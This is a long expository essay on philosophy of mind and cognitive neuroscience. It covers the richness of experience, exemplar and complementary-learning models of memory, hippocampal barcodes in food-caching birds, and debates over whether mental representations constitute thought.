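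They prefer Kolmogorov complexity to entropy for measuring communication between people. If Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven when Alice talks about tennis, his thoughts are a reliable sign of hers, so the conditional entropy is low. But he hasn't understood her. The shortest program that constructs her thought from his would still be long, so the conditional Kolmogorov complexity is high.

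This framework doesn't settle whether Block is right. Ji and colleagues allow experience to depend either on the whole path that activity takes through working memory or only on the attractor where it ends up. In the first case, experience can contain much more than a report does, and in the second, it can't contain more than the attractor. Their equation can measure the loss only after someone has decided which neural activity corresponds to experience, and the two sides disagree about that.

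### Experience with the details left out

Block and his opponents agree that experience at least seems rich. Yetter-Chappell asks how little detail an experience could have. Anyone can think "a man walks into a bar" without thinking anything about the man's clothes, and she claims that what someone sees or hears can leave details out in this way too. Blurred letters on an optometrist's chart aren't an example. The viewer doesn't know which letters they are, but the blur is fully specified, since a printer could reproduce it exactly.

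Her best example is colour at the edge of vision. When she looks straight ahead, a lavender water bottle off to one side looks light, coloured and clearly not red, but not any specific colour. In dim light, by contrast, everything appears in definite shades of grey. Her description fits the anatomy of the visual system. The outer part of the retina has far fewer cones, the cells that respond to colour, and the visual cortex pools and averages their signals.

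Someone who agrees with Block might say that the experience does include an exact shade, but one that can't be accessed. Yetter-Chappell answers with imaginary one-eyed aliens who have a blind spot, as people do, but report a hole in their vision at that spot. Their brains might be filling the hole with an experience that the aliens can't access, but it is much simpler to suppose that their vision has a hole. She thinks we should normally believe reports that match the physiology.

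Her rule seems to support the opposite conclusion in Sperling's experiment. Participants say they saw more letters than they can name, and their success when a tone cues which row to report shows that they took in the information. Applied consistently, her rule suggests that vision is sparse in some respects and rich in others, so neither side is entirely right.

She goes further with a principle she calls "More of the Same": if experiences can leave out some detail of a certain kind, there is no principled barrier to their leaving out more. People can hear a baby crying somewhere to their right without hearing exactly where. A barn owl can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, and might find it inconceivable that anyone could hear a cry without hearing precisely where it came from. People may be making the same mistake when they say it is impossible to have a visual experience of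 a triangle with no particular proportions.

The principle is persuasive for small steps, but it doesn't show that the steps can continue until nothing is left. We can easily accept a sound with no exact location, but it is harder to say what would remain of a sound that also had no particular pitch, loudness or duration.

Yetter-Chappell's water bottle example is enough to cast doubt on the importance of richness, so she doesn't need to go that far. She thinks artificial minds, if any become conscious, might have very sparse experiences, because engineers can decide what their internal codes include. Keeping only an outline of a scene doesn't by itself mean that an AI system lacks experience.

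### Felt character

Philosophers disagree about whether two people could tell all the same colours apart and use the same words for them, but have their experiences of red and green swapped. A tomato would look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. If this is possible, entropy can't be used to detect it. As Ji and colleagues point out, entropy depends on how probable the states are and not on their content, so swapping two experiences throughout leaves it unchanged. Kolmogorov complexity does depend on content, but only on the content of the string that someone has chosen to record, and a list of neural activity doesn't include how that activity feels.

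Ji and colleagues claim only to have made progress towards a physical explanation of why experience is rich and hard to describe. They accept that this may not close the "explanatory gap", the apparent failure of physical theories to explain why brain activity feels like anything. Illusionists, who hold that consciousness is an illusion, might think there is little left to explain once we know why it seems so hard to describe. Realists will say that the theory explains how much of an experience people can report but not why there is an experience at all.

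The framework helps with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Ji and colleagues distinguish between lacking knowledge and having a mind that works differently from someone else's. Applied to Mary, this could mean that her books describe the brain state of a person seeing red without putting her own brain into it. That would explain why she could know all the facts and still be surprised by red, but it leaves open why the state feels as it does once she is in it. Similarly, Yetter-Chappell thinks physiology can tell us a good deal about the structure of alien minds' experiences, but only an insider could know what those experiences feel like.

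When the patient tells the new nurse that he is frightened, the word carries only a few bits of information. If Ji and colleagues are right about how words work, she understands far more than that because her brain can enter a state somewhat like his. Someone who had never been afraid could write the same word in the notes and even use it to predict what the patient would do next.

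## How do brains store unique events and general patterns?

Sperling's experiments measured what people take in within about a second. Over days and years, people forget most of it, and psychologists divide what remains into two kinds of memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, and semantic memory is general knowledge detached from the events in which someone learned it. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses breakfast as an example, with episodic memory covering what you ate yesterday and semantic memory covering what people typically eat.

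Most people remember both unique events and general patterns. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin remembers how his mother looked when he turned up unannounced for her 60th birthday, but the moments that made his university friends important to him have merged into "a certain kind of warmth". Step 2 of the argument claims that minds attend to particular things as well as patterns. If so, brains should contain traces of particular things, which researchers can look for.

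### Averages and instances

Someone who learns a category, such as "dog", might store a summary of the dogs she has met or a memory of each one. In a prototype model, the summary is the category's average member, and she compares new things with it. In an exemplar model, she compares new things with all the instances she has stored.

The best-known exemplar model is the generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It relies on a rule that Roger Shepard had observed in the 1950s and that Conklin describes as nearly universal: the tendency to treat two things as equivalent falls exponentially with the distance between them. The similarity of a new item $i$ to a stored instance $j$ is

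$$s(i,j) = e^{-c\,d(i,j)}$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between them and $c$ sets how steeply similarity falls. The probability that someone puts the new item in category $A$ rather than $B$ is its total similarity to the stored members of $A$, divided by its total similarity to everything in store:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(i,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(i,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(i,b)}$$

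Suppose a forager is learning to tell two species of mushroom apart by cap width. She has seen three of species A, measuring 1, 2 and 9 cm, and three of species B, measuring 6, 7 and 8 cm. Now she finds one measuring 10 cm. With $c = 1$, the 9 cm mushroom adds 0.368 to the total for A, and the two small ones add almost nothing. The three B mushrooms together add 0.203 to the total for B. The model therefore gives a 64% chance that she will call the new one A. If she had kept only the averages, 4 cm for A and 7 cm for B, the same rule would give about 5%, because averaging loses the separate record of the unusual 9 cm mushroom.

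People also find it easy to classify typical category members they have never seen before. Conklin cites this as evidence that memory encodes central tendencies, but it doesn't show that the brain has stored an average. An exemplar model can produce the same effect, because a typical member resembles many stored instances.

Unlike Borges's Funes, an exemplar model can generalise without discarding anything. It finds the pattern by comparing a new case with stored ones, so it needs no summary beforehand. But the comparison needs a measure of distance. If mushrooms have colours, smells and locations as well as widths, that measure has to set how much each of these counts, just as lossy compression needs a measure of which errors are bad.

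### Memory for thousands of pictures

Exemplar models require people to store a great many instances, and experiments with pictures suggest that they can. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* describes one in which people looked at 2,560 slides for ten seconds each and still recognised over 90% of them several days later. In another, people who had seen 10,000 images were right 83% of the time when asked which of two images they had seen. The review *Visual memory* apparently describes the same experiment, by Lionel Standing, but puts accuracy above 90% even after a week. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so even the lower figure implies that people remembered about two-thirds of the pictures, or some 6,600.

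These figures show little about how much detail people remembered from each picture. The wrong picture in each pair was usually very different from the right one, so remembering "a dog on a beach" would often have been enough. Experiments on change blindness suggest that memory can contain that little detail. In one, an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions. While other people carried a door between them, a different person took the experimenter's place. Some pedestrians did not notice that they were now talking to someone else.

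In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues made the test harder, using pictures of 2,500 objects. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* illustrates the relevant distinctions with kitchen examples. You might remember whether you washed a spoon or a spatula, used the serrated knife or the smooth one, and left the toaster oven open or closed. Remembering only "a knife" would rule out a spatula but not another knife. The article reports that Brady's work and later studies found adults' visual memory to be surprisingly detailed as well as large.

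As with Sperling's tone, people looking at a picture of a toaster oven can't know which of its features a later question will depend on, so to do well they have to keep a range of details that might turn out to be useless. Any learner that can't tell in advance what will matter needs to do the same. The pedestrian's failure doesn't rule out this ability, because he had no reason to study a stranger's face, while people in a memory experiment look at each picture in order to remember it.

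### Why one network struggles to do both

Storing individual experiences is a poor way to generalise when they have many features. An afternoon, for example, would take thousands of numbers to describe. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that in a space with many dimensions, a new case is almost always far from the nearest stored one. In their simulations, a network that relied only on its stored examples generalised badly. A brain therefore also needs to learn which features predict others, and this is hard to combine with remembering single events.

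A small invented network shows how learning one event can damage the memory of another. Suppose the nurse parks in the hospital's two-storey garage, upstairs on a rainy Monday and downstairs on a sunny Tuesday. The network predicts the level by adding up a weight for each feature present: one for the garage, one for rain and one for sunshine. A total of 1 means upstairs and 0 means downstairs, and every weight starts at zero. To learn Monday in one go, the network raises the garage and rain weights to 0.5 each. On Tuesday the total comes to 0.5, which is too high, so the network lowers the garage and sunshine weights by 0.25 each. Tuesday is now right, but the total for Monday has fallen from 1 to 0.75 because both days depend on the garage weight.

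One remedy is to give each day its own connections. Learning about Tuesday then can't disturb what the network learned about Monday, but neither day helps it predict Wednesday. The other remedy is to alternate between the two days, correcting the network each time, until it gets both right. That works only if something has kept a record of Monday.

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, proposed by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly in 1995, brains use both remedies, each in a different place. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020) summarise the two roles in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, learns fast and gives each experience its own pattern of active neurons. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, so what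 it learns from one case affects how it treats others.

An event activates neurons across the cortex, and the hippocampus immediately links them to a sparse pattern of its own. Later, a fragment of the event, such as the sight of the garage, can reactivate the hippocampal pattern, which then restores the rest of the cortical activity. During rest, the hippocampus also replays its stored patterns without a cue. Each replay slightly changes the cortex's connections, and after many replays of many events, the cortex has learned what the events have in common.

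Recordings from animals support the idea of replay. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* explains that neurons in the hippocampus that were active while an animal moved around repeat their firing patterns at high speed when it rests. The article also notes that recent research suggests the hippocampus can do some abstracting of its own. The division between a store of events and a store of patterns may therefore be less clear than the theory suggests.

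### When learning from the past does harm

If the garage network trains alternately on Monday and Tuesday for long enough, its weights settle at $\tfrac{1}{3}$ for the garage, $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for rain and $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ for sunshine. It then gets both days exactly right, but it has overfitted to them. It predicts that the nurse will park upstairs whenever it rains, although the weather has nothing to do with where she finds a space.

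Sun and colleagues built a model to study this danger. A "teacher" network stands for the environment, a "notebook" for the hippocampus and a "student" for the cortex. In the main simulations, the teacher turns 100 input numbers into one output and adds random noise. The notebook stores each of 100 examples after one exposure, then replays them while the student adjusts its weights to reproduce them.

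When the teacher added no noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new cases. When about 80% of the variation in the output was predictable, the student improved for a while and then got worse because it began to learn the noise. When only about 5% was predictable, replay did more harm than good from the start. Earlier models mostly represented a perfectly reliable environment, where this problem doesn't arise.

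Sun and colleagues propose that the brain transfers a memory to the cortex only for as long as this improves generalisation. Their example is a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her cortex should learn that birds fly and that fresh strawberries are sweet, but not that her father's shirt was the colour of the strawberries, since that coincidence won't help her predict anything. She may still remember the shirt, but on this theory the memory will always depend on her hippocampus.

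An arbitrary fact can still be predictable. No general principle explains why Paris is the capital of France, but it will still be the capital the next time the subject comes up, so the fact belongs in the cortex. Sun and colleagues argue that a memory's predictability determines where it ends up, however detailed it is, whereas some rival theories hold that the most detailed parts of a memory stay in the hippocampus permanently. What counts as noise depends on the learner, as it does under the minimum description length principle. A relationship that is too complicated for the student to represent, or that depends on something it can't observe, affects it exactly as random noise does.

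The theory predicts that damage to the hippocampus should spare old memories of predictable things, which the cortex has had time to learn, but destroy memories of unpredictable things, however old they are. Researchers have found patients and animals with each pattern, and some with no loss of earlier memories at all, and the model can reproduce all of these results. Sun and colleagues nevertheless call the match inconclusive, because nobody knows how to measure how predictable most experiments or real experiences are. Since the model can fit opposite findings by adjusting predictability, testing the theory requires experiments that vary predictability deliberately. The theory must also explain how a brain could tell which relationships are reliable. The model can do this by holding back some examples to test the student, but its designers doubt that brains set memories aside this way.

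### Rebuilding the predictable parts

A memory can mix predictable and surprising elements, and storing both in the same way would be wasteful. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) describe how a brain might divide them. In their model, the cortex is a network that compresses each scene into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the scene from them. The hippocampus is a separate network that can memorise a pattern after one exposure.

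Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The cortical network rebuilds the scene and compares each part with what the person is seeing. It rebuilds the trees well, so the hippocampus stores only something like the concept "forest" for them. The hippocampus stores the animal in sensory detail because the network rebuilds it badly. When the person remembers the scene, the network generates a typical forest from the concept, and the stored details replace the parts that were wrong.

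Spens and Burgess tested this on simple pictures of coloured shapes, to which they had added white squares that the cortical network could not predict. The method resembles a two-part code, but it is lossy because it does not record errors below a chosen threshold. When they raised the threshold, the hippocampal network stored less, and the remembered scenes became more typical and less accurate.

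People's memories show the same bias. After studying a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", many people recall a related word that wasn't on it, such as "sleep". The model makes this mistake too and, like people, makes it more often with longer lists. If the nurse remembers her patient filling in the crossword with a pen, she may have seen the pen, or her brain may have supplied it because people who do crosswords usually hold one.

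*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* proposes a model in which the hippocampus stores a compressed version of a whole sequence of events, which the cortex then expands. In a simulation with 500 short stories, the cortex's reconstructions came closer to the originals with training but still contained distortions. If memory works this way, even the record of a single event is partly a summary.

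Spens and Burgess differ from Sun and colleagues about what happens to a surprising detail. Sun and colleagues argue that a detail that doesn't help prediction should never leave the hippocampus. In Spens and Burgess's account, the cortex may eventually learn to rebuild the event so well that the hippocampal record becomes unnecessary. Their simulations can't show which details a real brain would lose first, because they leave out decay and any limit on what the hippocampus can hold.

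Neither model selects details for their importance. In the forest example, both would use as much storage for a strange but harmless beetle as for an equally unfamiliar snake. They would keep only the gist of an expected remark, even if its exact wording turned out to matter a week later. Surprise is a reasonable guide to what a brain can't reconstruct, but step 4 of the argument is about details that matter to what a person thinks or does. Other processes may favour those details. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, marks memories of rewarding experiences for extra replay.

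### A label for one event

All of these models assume that the hippocampus can give a single event its own pattern of activity. Black-capped chickadees are good animals for testing this assumption because they hide thousands of seeds and use memory to find them. Each hiding is a brief event at a definite place and time. Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024), in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, recorded from the hippocampus while birds hid sunflower seeds in an arena 76 cm square. The arena had 128 holes, each covered by a rubber flap, and a bird hid roughly 70 to 150 seeds in a typical session.

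Just over half of the neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular area. Their activity changes gradually as the bird moves, so two neighbouring holes produce similar patterns. When the bird hid a seed, another pattern appeared for about a second. Most excitatory neurons, the kind that make other neurons more likely to fire, stopped firing. A typical one fired above its average rate only 7% of the times the bird hid a seed, but when it did, the burst was often among the strongest ever recorded from it. The combination of active neurons was different for each hole, even for holes 5 cm apart.

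Chettih and colleagues call this pattern a barcode. The barcode returned when the bird retrieved the seed and, more weakly, when it lifted the flap to check on the seed. It hardly appeared when the bird landed beside the hole without opening the flap.

There is good evidence that a barcode picks out a single event, rather than a kind of action such as hiding a seed in the third hole from the left. Chettih and colleagues compared separate hidings in the same hole and found that the barcodes differed, and differed more if the bird had hidden other seeds there in between. Apart from an effect that faded after about five minutes, the passage of time alone made little difference. When the bird retrieved a seed, its neural activity was more like the barcode from the last time it had hidden a seed in that hole than like the barcodes from other times it had hidden one there, even 45 minutes later.

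The barcode identifies an event without summarising it. Summaries are useful for prediction because similar events have similar summaries. Unlike a place code, the barcode for one hole would not help someone guess the barcode for the hole beside it. Other hippocampal activity carries the content of the memory. The place code reflects where the bird is, and some neurons respond to the presence of a seed. Chettih and colleagues suggest that the barcode links these signals, so that one part of a memory can bring back the rest. They compare it to the hash codes that computers use to look up records, which can locate a record without describing what is in it.

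Sparse patterns make good labels because there are so many of them. If each event activated exactly seven neurons in a group of 100, the group could produce about 16 billion different patterns. Two random patterns would have an average of about 0.5 active neurons in common. A brain could therefore store many similar events with little risk of confusing them, as long as their labels differed.

However, the labels aren't completely arbitrary. Barcodes for separate hidings in the same hole differ from each other, but they are far more alike than barcodes for hidings in neighbouring holes.

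Fang, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*, show how a network could generate such labels. The neurons in their network receive a place code and also influence one another through random connections. Activity follows the place code when these connections have no effect, but strong enough connections scramble it, so that neighbouring places produce very different patterns, although some of the place code survives. The network then strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, which stores the barcode along with the place and the seed. In simulations, barcodes reduced interference between memories of similar events. The model also explains how the same neurons can take part in both codes, as they do in chickadees. The mechanism works in the model, but whether the birds use it is unknown.

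### Does the barcode guide the bird?

Chettih and colleagues found that the barcode began to return about a quarter of a second before the bird's beak touched the flap. By then the bird had already chosen the hole. Smulders and Cheng argue in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?* (2025) that this timing looks more like cued recall, in which seeing the hole triggers the memory, than free recall, in which the bird would think of the hole while somewhere else. Cued recall would suit a bird that forages where it hides its food, since the bird could remember each seed as it approached.

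The evidence is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers aligned the recordings to the moment of arrival and averaged them, so an earlier reactivation whose timing varied from trip to trip would have disappeared. The arena was also so small that a bird could in principle see every hole from anywhere in it, whereas marsh tits, a related species, typically leave at least two metres between seeds in the wild.

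Other neuroscientists doubt that barcodes are episodic memory in the human sense. In The Transmitter's *Neural ‘barcodes’ help seed-stashing birds recall their hidden hauls* (2023), John Sakon says that the recordings show what the bird hid and where, but not that it remembers when. He also wants to know whether reactivating a barcode makes a successful retrieval more likely. Nelson Spruston, one of Sun's co-authors, adds that a group of neurons can become active again without the animal consciously experiencing a memory. The barcode is therefore evidence about how the brain stores unique events, but not about what, if anything, the bird feels when it remembers them.

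### Cells for one person and for one episode

Evidence from people comes mostly from epilepsy patients, because surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Horgan describes how the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried, with his patients' consent, used these electrodes to record single neurons while the patients looked at pictures. One neuron responded to Bill Clinton, whether the patient saw a colour photograph, a black-and-white one, a drawing or his printed name. In 2005 Horgan met a 21-year-old patient with a neuron that responded only to pictures of Sylvester Stallone as the boxer Rocky. (A patient sees a limited set of pictures, so nobody can be sure that the neuron would have ignored everything else in the world.)

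Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, one of Fried's collaborators, calls these neurons concept cells. The Clinton cell compresses heavily, ignoring nearly everything that varies from one picture of Clinton to another, yet it represents one man and not presidents in general. A compact internal model can therefore represent an individual, though the dispute tends to separate the two. The cell probably couldn't tell Clinton from an exact duplicate, since even a drawing of him activates it. It presumably represents Clinton rather than the duplicate because he is the one the patient learned about through television and newspapers.

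Other human neurons seem to respond to particular episodes. A 2023 study by Luca Kolibius and colleagues, cited by Chettih and colleagues, found hippocampal neurons that represented a combination of things occurring together, such as several objects in one scene. These neurons didn't respond to the objects separately, so they can't be adding up responses to familiar parts. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* calls such neurons human episode cells. They may be the closest known human counterpart of the chickadee's barcodes.

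Brains store both general patterns and particular events, and they appear to give some events a code of their own. This supports step 2, because a brain can't keep a record of one event without registering something that sets it apart. It also weakens step 5, because the memory of a unique event can itself be a representation, so what is unique in a situation doesn't have to reach the mind in some other way. Someone who writes down "sleep" after studying the word list has a memory that is about the list, is mistaken, and determines what she writes. The barcode is a less clear case. It stands for one hiding of one seed, and it would be wrong if it reappeared at a different hole, but nobody has yet shown that it guides what the bird does.

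A defender of step 5 can reply that a record in the brain is still a tool, just like the phone number on the nurse's notepad, and that thinking is what she does with it. On that view, the nurse may well have needed a stored trace of yesterday's crossword to notice today's folded newspaper, but noticing it involved more than having the trace.

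## Are representations what thought is made of, or tools it sometimes uses?

Suppose the nurse remembers that her patient did the crossword yesterday. Anyone who calls this memory a tool has to say who uses it and what her thinking consists of, if not representations. The question also matters outside philosophy because virtually all theories in psychology and cognitive science use representation, as Ryder (2009) observes in *Problems of representation I*.

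In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan distinguishes a representation's physical form, which lets it cause things, from its meaning. Philosophers call the form the vehicle and the meaning the content. The vehicle of the nurse's memory is some pattern in her brain, and the content is that her patient did the crossword yesterday.

Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of having representations and passing from one to the next. On his view, the memory is part of the thinking, not a tool the thinker uses. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accept that people have representations in their heads, but only for certain tasks. The nurse needs one for yesterday's crossword, which is over, but perhaps not for the newspaper in front of her. Nancy Salay thinks that representations are mainly public things, such as words and maps, which people learn to use with each other before they can use them silently.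 Fictionalists consider talk of representations in the brain a convenient fiction. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, compares it to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets.

Step 5 requires representations to be tools that a thinker uses for some of her thinking. Clark and Toribio's view and Salay's both fit this. If the fictionalists are right, representations are tools of the scientists who study the nurse, and she doesn't use them at all.

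### Thought as a series of representations

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar. Computers show how this could work. A computer can go from "if the paper is folded, he hasn't read it" and "the paper is folded" to "he hasn't read it" by matching only the shapes of the symbols, and the conclusion will be true whenever the premises are. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added that anyone who can think that the patient is worrying his daughter can also think that the daughter is worrying the patient. We would expect this if people build both thoughts from the same parts.

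This is good evidence that some thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. It is weaker evidence about recognising a face or catching a falling cup, where it is hard to say what the parts would be. So it better supports the claim that reasoning uses representations than the claim that all thought does.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains representation without requiring inner sentences. Salay's *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* (2021) sets out Shea's account before criticizing it. Shea looks at what a system achieves persistently and despite obstacles. A rat that has found food somewhere will return by the shortest route, or by a longer one if something blocks its way. Some states of its brain correspond to places, and if this correspondence explains how the rat keeps reaching the food, those states represent the places. Shea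 writes, "Correlations turn into content when they are exploited by a system." On this account, a thermostat has no representations, because it can't persist despite obstacles and a description of its parts explains everything it does.

Shea argues that we explain less if we leave out the content, because a list of which neurons fired and which muscles contracted would explain each journey but not why such different journeys end at the same spot. Salay objects that Shea compares his explanation only with this kind of detailed list. Dynamical systems theory, which uses equations to describe how a whole system changes over time, offers explanations of goal-directed behaviour that mention neither representations nor individual neurons. Her objection is fair, but it would be stronger if a dynamical account explained the same rat's behaviour as well as Shea's does. In any case, Shea argues only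 that some inner states are representations, which someone can accept while denying that thought consists of them.

### Ramsey's test

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that older theories in cognitive science, which compared the mind to a computer running a program, needed representations, but that many newer ones use the word for states that do something other than represent. He compares this to Copernicus keeping the solid spheres of earlier astronomy after realising that the Earth turns, which meant that no sphere was needed to carry the stars around it.

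He therefore sets theorists what he calls the job description challenge, which is to explain in physical terms what a state does that makes it a representation. If a biologist called an organ a pump but could say only that it absorbs a chemical, she would not have explained what makes it a pump. A compass needle's dependence on magnetic north explains what it indicates, but the needle serves as a representation because travellers use it to find their way. Driftwood that happens to lie in the pattern of a map represents nothing until someone follows it. Nobody inside a brain reads its states, so a theorist must explain how a state can function as a representation without a reader.

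Many states fail this test. Salay's *Representation* quotes a passage in which Ramsey compares the metal strip in a thermostat to the firing pin of a gun. The strip connects the temperature to the furnace, as the pin connects the trigger to the shot, and nobody thinks the pin represents anything. But Ramsey thinks maps can do their job without a reader. A robot vacuum cleaner steers successfully by its floor plan because the plan's layout matches the room's. Its bumper, which makes the wheels reverse when it hits something, is more like the firing pin. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey concludes that only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind deserve the name.

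This conclusion supports step 5 less than it seems to. It removes representations from many theories of the brain, but it doesn't rule out the sort Craik described, small-scale models, which are what defenders of internal models care about.

### Managing without stand-ins

Working robots illustrated Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1980s. The part of Herbert that found cans drove the robot up to one but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started reaching whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert therefore needed no central record of where the cans were.

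Tim van Gelder's example, from a 1995 paper, is the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. An engineer might design a program that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the steam valve and starts again. The program would need a symbol for the speed. Watt's governor has a spindle that the engine turns, with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the valve. At a steady speed, the angle $\theta$ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

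$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $\Omega$ is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long settle at about 60° when the spindle turns once a second, and at about 70° when it turns 1.2 times a second.

This makes the angle look like a representation of the speed. But if the load on the engine suddenly drops and the spindle jumps to 1.2 turns a second, the arms are at first still near 60°. As they rise, they close the valve and change the speed they supposedly represent. Van Gelder concluded that the arms and the engine influence each other all the time, and that "represent" is too crude a word for this relationship. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arms do stand in for the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through them. Van Gelder has the better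 case on Ramsey's test, since the arms seem to work like the firing pin. Even so, a governor can control an engine's speed without thinking, so it is weak evidence about how the nurse thinks.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more general argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). A tree's rings vary with its age, but they have no content, meaning nothing about them can be true or false. Theories like Shea's start from correspondences of this kind, and Hutto and Myin doubt that any of them has explained how content comes from such correspondences. They conclude that animals, and people in much of what they do, respond to the world without representing it, and that content begins with language and shared customs. Shea can answer that the rat's brain states guide its behavior, whereas the rings guide nothing the tree does. Hutto and Myin would accept this difference but deny that guiding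 an animal well is the same as being true.

Jay Garfield thinks mental representation is a worn-out metaphor. In *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, he points out that people use a representation when they can't have the original, as when he sends his parents photographs of their grandchildren because plane tickets cost too much. If the children are in the room, he sees no reason for his brain to present them to him a second time. He also asks what would look at this second presentation, and whether it would need a third. The argument works against pictures in the head, but less well against states like the rat's, which can guide the animal without anything looking at them.

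In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Clark and Toribio reply to all such views that some problems are "representation-hungry". These include thinking about what is absent, what doesn't exist and what might have happened instead. They also include picking out things that share an abstract property but don't look alike, such as everything in the ward that belongs to one patient. Salay's examples include remembering a card's PIN, making plans and regretting something. Herbert could pick up a can in front of it but couldn't have wondered whether someone had taken one away.

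In Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's experiments, people took longer to decide whether two drawings showed the same block figure when the angle between the figures was greater. Many psychologists inferred that people rotate an image in their heads. Garfield suggests that when the blocks are absent, the brain instead re-runs much of what it does when someone watches real blocks turn. On this view, if the brain re-presents anything, it re-presents the seeing and not the blocks. Garfield may be right about how imagination works, but someone who imagines the blocks turning can get their shape wrong and so give the wrong answer. A re-run that can mislead them about the blocks in this way is a representation, even though it isn't a picture.

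### Content as a way of describing the brain

Egan (2026) thinks realists and fictionalists are both mistaken. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* starts with a physical system that adds. To explain how it works, we map its physical states to numbers so that each transition matches a sum. David Marr's theory of vision similarly describes an early stage that takes in light intensities across an image and produces the rate at which they change. Egan calls the numbers "mathematical contents" and sees little point in asking whether the brain really represents them. The mapping is justified if it captures how the mechanism works.

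A scientist may add that the output represents an edge. Egan calls this a gloss, an informal description that serves a purpose. It connects the mechanism to what the scientist set out to explain, how animals see shapes, and lets her count some responses as correct and others as mistakes. But her purpose affects which gloss she chooses. When a frog flicks out its tongue, the state in its brain correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Someone studying the frog's survival may say the state means "food", and someone studying the mechanism may prefer "small dark moving thing".

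Orlandi is not persuaded, because the frog's state could still represent something even if we can't say exactly what, and some interpretations are plainly worse than others. A barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but what it measures in each case depends on where it is and how it works, as well as on the interests of the person describing it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, argues that in some studies content plays the explanatory role that Egan denies it, even by her own strict criteria.

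Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that one can combine realism about the vehicles with Egan's view of their content. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that scientists want a theory that still holds in environments where a particular gloss would make no sense. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that Egan's mathematical contents fail standard requirements for content, including determinacy. For example, a circuit that computes "and" when a high voltage means "true" computes "or" when a high voltage means "false".

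Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) treats representation as one of several analogies that neuroscientists use because the brain is too complicated to describe literally. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, explains that the analogy is with public symbols, which are about things they have no physical connection to. It lets a neuroscientist relate brain activity to a distant cup while ignoring the many steps in between. Part of Chirimuuta's argument concerns particularity. No two neurons are exactly alike, so any theory of the brain has to ignore most of their differences. But this is a point about scientists' models of the brain, and it doesn't tell us what the brain's own models leave out. Burnston objects that she sometimes states flatly that the brain could not be a computer, though on her own view such a claim makes sense only within some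 other simplifying framework.

Neither view gives the six-step argument much support. Egan treats ordinary beliefs the same way as brain states. Saying that water is at 20°C places its temperature on a scale without implying that the water contains a number. Saying that a nurse believes her patient is ill similarly uses a sentence to identify one of her states. If that is right, an AI system's states could have content in the same sense that the nurse's do.

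### Salay: contact first

In Salay's view, the basic relation between a mind and the world is the experience of dealing with things directly, which involves no representation. When a barking dog threatens her, her heart races, adrenaline rises and she backs off, all at once, without comparing it with other dogs she remembers or concluding that it is dangerous. She thinks representing the world comes later and needs something like language. *Learning How to Represent* (Salay, 2019) argues that simple associative learning is enough to produce a representation user, given an architecture that lets the learner build new abilities on earlier ones. Her 2025 book, *How Words Help Us Think*, develops this position, which she summarises as the claim that using representations, even in thought, is a learned skill. She considers the skill important. *An Externalist Account of Representational Intentionality*,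 Queen's University's description of the book, contrasts a leaf drifting on the wind with a person who decides to walk to the shop for food, a decision that depends on being able to think about situations that aren't in front of her.

Salay illustrates the benefit with experiments in which an animal points to either a large or a small pile of treats. Another animal gets that pile and the chooser gets the other, so the chooser should point to the small one. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys find this very hard with real food, but they do better with tokens they have learned to associate with food. She explains that a representation is "stripped of the contextual details we experience in perception", so it doesn't tempt the animal as food does. The experiments support her claim that representations can be useful because they leave things out. They also suggest that an animal can use a public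 representation without language, if someone trains it.

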